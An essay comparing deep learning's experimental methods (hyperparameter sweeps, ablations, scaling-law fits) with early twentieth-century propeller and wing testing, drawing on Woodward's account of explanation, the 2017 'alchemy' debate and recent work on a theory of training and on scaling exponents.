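James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argued that an explanation must let people work out how an outcome would have changed under different conditions, not just show that the outcome was to be expected (Woodward, 1997). Durand's propeller chart does this in a small way. It gives 347 pounds of thrust for a certain propeller at 72 miles an hour and 1,200 turns a minute, as well as the thrust at other speeds, so it explains, up to a point, why the thrust was 347 pounds and not 300.

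A relation can explain something only if it is what Woodward (2000) calls invariant. It must relate changes in one quantity to changes in another. "Every propeller in the first series was three feet across" is true, but it doesn't relate any changes. The relation must also continue to hold when someone intervenes to change the first quantity. Language models released later tend to have lower losses, but delaying a finished model's release by a year wouldn't lower its loss.

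For Hitchcock and Woodward, an ideal intervention affects the outcome only through the quantity it changes, and a controlled experiment tries to approximate this. Deep learning experiments often fall short of this ideal. Hugging Face couldn't test its attention heads without also changing the model's size or depth, and nobody can raise one source's share of a data mix without lowering another's.

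A relation may hold only for small changes, or only in some kinds of network. What-if knowledge and explanation therefore differ partly in degree. Durand's chart doesn't cover a third blade width or show why the curve has its shape. A theory that derived the curve from the motion of the air would do both. It would be a better explanation than the chart because people could use it to answer many more what-if questions.

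### What a sweep, an ablation and a scaling fit supply

A sweep gives the loss at each tested setting, to within seed noise. If the settings are close together and the loss varies smoothly, the experimenter can also estimate the loss between them. These estimates are valid for the batch size, optimizer and run length of the sweep, and the results don't show how far beyond those conditions the estimates hold. Porian and colleagues at first found that small batches did badly, but this was true only while they held the optimizer's β2 at 0.95.

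The search method also affects how much the experimenter learns about what would happen if the settings changed. A grid covers its whole range evenly, while Bayesian optimisation concentrates its runs near the best settings, which helps to find them but leaves few results elsewhere. Neither method explains why a setting produces the loss it does. A high loss at a large learning rate might come from unstable training or from noisy gradients, and the table of losses would look the same in both cases.

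Ablations come closer to Woodward's ideal, because the experimenter removes one component and tries to leave everything else unchanged. A well-run ablation shows that the component made a difference in that system, but not how general the effect is. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Khatri and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling of the baseline but hardly affected that of the complete recipe, so the relation between arithmetic precision and the ceiling is not invariant.

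Such a failure can still help researchers find the reason, because knowing where an effect appears and disappears lets them rule out explanations that predict it everywhere. The mismatch in probabilities that Khatri and colleagues suspected fits the pattern, but the evidence would be stronger if researchers measured the mismatch in every version and found that the ceiling changed with it.

A scaling fit predicts what would happen if model size or the number of training tokens changed, often very accurately within the range of its runs. Most users, however, want to know about a model far outside this range. The fit also depends on everything the experimenters held fixed. The 2020 law described networks trained with the warm-up and batch size used in its experiments quite well, but it was bad advice for developers who could change both.

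A good fit doesn't establish the meanings given to the terms of the usual loss formula, such as the loss from having too few weights, though these meanings can make the formula look like an explanation. For example, the constant that is supposed to measure the unpredictability of text changed when Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit, although the text was the same.

### Loss and behaviour

Most of these experiments record only the loss, which is averaged over ordinary text and can barely change even when predictions on a few decisive tokens change a lot. For example, a change to the training could make a model stop refusing dangerous requests without measurably changing its loss.

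When researchers compute the loss, the model predicts each token from text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Later reinforcement learning can also change its behaviour.

An experimenter can sweep a design variable and count refusals or false statements instead. The experimenter then knows how changing the variable affects those counts on the prompts they tried.

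In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) consider a related objection, that their proposed theory of the training process is too zoomed in to capture what people care about. They reply that researchers can study networks at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Their theory would be the physics, while a model's capabilities, personality and goals belong to the psychology. This division is reasonable, but it means even a complete theory of the loss would leave much of a model's behaviour for others to explain.

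### Airfoil theory against 80 propellers

Testing and theory are not alternatives, and the propeller researchers used both. Durand and Lesley, in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, which is NACA Report 196, checked how well a calculation could reproduce their wind-tunnel results for 80 model propellers. The calculation treats each slice of a blade as a small wing, or airfoil:

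1. Choose five places along the blade and note its width, angle and cross-section at each.
2. From the forward speed and the revolutions, calculate the angle at which the air meets each section.
3. Look up the lift and drag that a straight wing with the same cross-section produced at that angle.
4. Convert these forces into thrust and resistance to turning, and add them up along the blade.

In their worked example, a three-foot propeller with a pitch of 2.7 feet moves forward 1.5 feet per turn. The air meets the blade at about 16.5 degrees four inches from the axis and at 11.3 degrees ten inches out. Adding up the forces gives an efficiency of 0.663.

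The lift and drag in step 3 came from more tests. Five sections on each of 80 propellers make 400 sections, but many were identical, so 48 small wings were enough to represent them all. The California Institute of Technology tested these wings in its own wind tunnel.

Durand and Lesley left out several known effects, including the way a propeller speeds up the air in front of it and the way blades disturb one another. No accepted theory gave the size of these corrections. They hoped that the calculation would be wrong in some regular way, so that one simple correction based on the tests could repair it. These are the results for 300 computed values of each quantity within the usual working range:

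| | Power coefficient | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value too low | 153 | 140 |
| Computed value too high | 147 | 157 |
| Same as the test | 0 | 3 |
| Close to the test | 44 within 2 per cent | 48 within one point |
| Average difference | 7.6 per cent | 3.2 points |

No single correction could help, because the calculation was too high about as often as it was too low. The errors did show some pattern, with the computed power usually too low for narrow blades, which had about the same proportions as the test wings, and generally too high for wide blades. But Durand and Lesley judged the errors too large and too irregular to recommend the simple theory for anything beyond rough estimates and comparisons.

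An average error of 3.2 points is larger than the difference between many competing designs, so a designer still needed the tests to choose between them. But theory let a designer use the measurements of 48 sections to estimate the performance of propellers that nobody had carved, such as one with a new pitch. The propeller tests showed how far to trust these estimates.

Sometimes the combination also provides a reason. Vincenti described such a case from his supersonic tunnel. A 1946 theory by Allen Puckett predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward. Vincenti's group built one wing with its thickest part 20 per cent of the way back and another with it at 50 per cent. The first had more drag, contrary to the prediction.

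Puckett's theory left out friction, which is much greater where the air close to the wing is turbulent. To find out where this happened, the group coated the wings with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, and dusted the wings with talcum powder. The powder stuck where the surface was still wet, which meant that the flow there had been smooth. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with its thickest part in the middle, but only a quarter of the wing with its thickest part forward. Engineers already knew that rising pressure tends to make the flow turbulent, and Puckett had calculated that the pressure rose over more of the second wing. Its shape therefore increased friction while reducing the kind of drag that his theory included.

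The group could not have learned this from two drag readings. They needed a theory of pressure, knowledge of turbulence from slower wings, and a way to measure a quantity that links the wing's shape to its drag. Deep learning researchers are better placed to make that kind of measurement because, as Simon and colleagues point out, they can record every weight, gradient and intermediate result of a training run.

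### Likeness and descent

There is good evidence that deep learning practice and engineering parameter variation do the same thing. In both, practitioners vary quantities over a planned range, measure performance, use small versions to predict large ones, and publish charts for other designers. These similarities don't establish that deep learning practice descends from the engineering method.

However, this similarity isn't evidence that one practice came from the other. People who have a device with many variables, an inadequate theory and affordable tests are likely to arrive at this method on their own. Durand and Lesley ran a full factorial design in 1917, some years before the statistician Ronald Fisher made the case for such designs in agriculture.

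To show that deep learning inherited parameter variation from engineering, a historian would have to trace how the method spread, using citations in early papers, textbooks, course notes, and the careers of people who moved from engineering into neural networks. Some individual borrowings are clear. Newell took the word "ablation" from medicine. Mao and Du took their formulas for data mixes from Scheffé's work on mixture experiments, but in 2026, when sweeps and ablations were already routine. Response surface methods came from the chemical industry, and an IsoFLOP parabola is mathematically a simple response surface, but that doesn't tell us where its inventors got the idea.

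Shared vocabulary is equally weak evidence of descent. Vincenti used the term "engineering science" for research that resembles science but serves design. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, also called deep learning partly an "engineering science", by which he meant the invention of new artefacts. The two uses don't show that one came from the other. The likeness is well supported, but these scattered cases neither establish nor rule out a longer line of influence.

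The likeness also has limits, which affect how long a result stays useful. Durand began with about fifteen variables and used theory to reduce them, for a given shape, to the single ratio V/nd. Deep learning has a few rules of this kind. With the simplest optimizer, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged. For optimizers such as Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. The µP rules, derived partly from theory, give similar adjustments for changes in width.

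But most design variables have no accepted rule, and they interact. For depth, Simon and colleagues describe two ways of keeping a network stable as it gets deeper. One divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers, and the other divides it by the square root of that number. The resulting networks behave qualitatively differently, and theorists don't yet know which case matters more.

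Designs also change faster than they did in the 1920s. Durand and Lesley could spend ten years on propellers because a chart from 1917 still described something people wanted to build. A team that spends months on a factorial study of one form of attention may find that other developers have already replaced that form. The old runs can't show whether the same effects hold for the new design.

### The charge of alchemy

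In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He was speaking at the machine learning conference then called NIPS, where he and Ben Recht received an award for their earlier work on random features. Alchemists did make useful discoveries, and Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compared them to cryptographers before Claude Shannon gave cryptography a theory.

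Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they mainly wanted better experiments, though many listeners had taken their talk as a demand for more mathematics. They objected to "trying things until they work" and asked for controlled experiments of the kind physicists use to explain complex systems, but they were not asking anyone to slow down. In a later talk, described in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed ablation, deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still worked.

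Their best argument is that architectures and optimizers develop together. Practitioners adjust an architecture until the usual optimizer can train it. A faster optimizer may then give worse results on that architecture, which was kept only because it suited the old one. A benchmark result can't separate the merits of the optimizer from those of the architecture. This worry applies to comparisons between AdamW and its challengers, since many of the transformers in those tests were developed while AdamW or its close relatives were standard. The weak baselines in several optimizer papers also support the demand for better controls.

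One of the failures Rahimi and Recht described in their talk came from a change in rounding that turned an optimizer setting of 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero. They conceded that this was a software bug and not a flaw in the method.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the aerodynamics of flight. His strongest point was that machine learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well in many cases, because they came with no mathematical guarantees. He compared this preference for provable methods to looking for lost keys under a street light because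 the light is better there.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject a method because it lacks a theory. It is a much weaker reply to Rahimi and Recht, who asked for controlled experiments. Such experiments don't require a theory and would not have led anyone to abandon neural networks. LeCun's list also simplifies the history. Engineers had a theory of propeller blades by 1893, ten years before the first powered airplane flight, but it was too inaccurate for choosing between designs. LeCun later took a position not far from Rahimi and Recht's. According to Hammoudeh and colleagues, he called trial and error legitimate though inefficient, and insisted that deep learning needs a theory.

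### Empirical laws as a stage on the way to theory

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. It would predict averages and totals, such as the loss, from the basic equations of training, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. They regard scaling laws as an early stage of it. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases were also found as regularities in measurements before physicists explained them.

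Their case is most convincing where this has already happened in deep learning. Researchers trained networks with plain gradient descent, using all the data at every step, and tracked the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For several architectures and learning rates, the sharpness rose during training and then levelled off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

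A short calculation explains the number. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is λw²/2, where w is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is λw, so one step changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and the weights settle. With λ = 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so the weights swing from side to side in growing steps. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 200 here. In a real network the valley isn't perfectly regular, and the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

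This is an explanation in Woodward's sense. It predicts, for example, that halving the learning rate doubles the level at which the sharpness settles. But it is incomplete, since nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

Scaling laws have not reached this stage. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings, and that theory still plays little part in daily practice. Theorists can completely solve only systems far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues answer critics who say that decades of failure should settle the matter by arguing that researchers now have much richer experiments, that many more people are working on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

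One weakness of the comparison with physics is that it uses only laws that survived. The Titius–Bode rule for the spacing of the planets fitted Uranus when astronomers discovered it in 1781, but it failed badly for Neptune and has no accepted derivation. The 2020 scaling law also looked like a law of nature until researchers changed the warm-up. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show whether an empirical law is a step towards a theory or a product of how people ran the experiment.

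### Fixed exponents and variable coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further in June 2026. They argued that the exponents for today's language models are already explained and that researchers should turn to the coefficients. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ,

where m is the width of the network, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. Each exponent has its own proposed cause. The power of one third comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, whose gradients fade as the model grows more confident. The width term comes from storing more concepts than the network has dimensions, so that they interfere with one another. The depth term comes from many similar layers averaging out each other's errors.

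The allocation rule then follows. The number of weights is about 12m²ℓ, so if width and depth grow together, it grows as the cube of the width, and the last two terms shrink as N^(−1/3). The size and data exponents are then equal, which makes the allocation exponent exactly 0.5. The avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute divides it by about 1.5. The best number of tokens per weight depends only on coefficients:

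D/N = (c_D/c_N)³,

where c_N combines the width and depth coefficients. A 10 per cent change in the ratio inside the brackets changes the recommended tokens per weight by a third, which is a good reason to study the coefficients.

If this is right, researchers could have known the correct exponent without training hundreds of models. Some evidence supports it. An exponent of one third lies within two standard errors of both exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from 240 Chinchilla runs. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time as a free parameter in four models from the open Pythia family and got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

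They also admit the hypothesis needs more testing. The formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, so they left out the least-trained Chinchilla runs and, when fitting width and depth, the two smallest Pythia models. These exclusions are legitimate, but they make the claim harder to refute. For example, the transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had a compute exponent of 0.093, well below one sixth, but a defender of the theory could say those models were too small.

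The main rival view is that the exponents come from the data. In many theories, the loss follows a power law because some words, facts and skills are much more common than others, and a model learns the common ones first. One such theory uses the statistics of language to predict a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches early training. Liu and Gore suggest that each view may be right for a different stage of training.

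They claim that the exponents stay the same when the data or the details of the architecture change. The evidence so far comes mostly from comparing existing model families. A direct test would be to train the same architecture, over a wide range of sizes, on texts with deliberately different statistics and check whether only the coefficients changed.

### The argument that use must outrun explanation

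Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, doubts that full explanation is possible. Cheng argues that for complex systems, practice has to come before theory and may always stay ahead of it. Watt improved the steam engine without waiting for thermodynamics. Shannon studied next-letter prediction around 1948, yet no theory showed in advance that training large networks to predict text would produce reasoning and conversation.

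The central argument is a proof by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules that describes everything it does. Such a set is an expert system, the kind of program researchers built in the 1980s by writing specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist.

The last step doesn't follow. The expert systems of the 1980s contained the rules that people had managed to write down by then. A set of rules that fully described a language model would by definition be as capable as the model, however poor the earlier rules were. The proof shows only that nobody has written such rules yet. Its standard for an explanation is also too high. Durand's charts and the calculation of 2/η both let us answer what-if questions without listing what a device will do in every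 possible case.

The paper's account of skill contains a better argument, which it illustrates with a butcher from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The right angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, how far the blade has gone in and the force behind it, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng concludes that if-then rules can't capture variables that are so closely linked. That may be true of a short list of rules, and it fairly describes why sweeps that change one hyperparameter at a time go wrong. But physicists routinely write equations for quantities that all affect one another, such as the positions of planets that pull on each other. Linked variables make a theory harder to find and use, but they don't show that none exists. Watt's example fits this too, because thermodynamics eventually explained the steam engine, and engineers then used that theory to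 design better engines.
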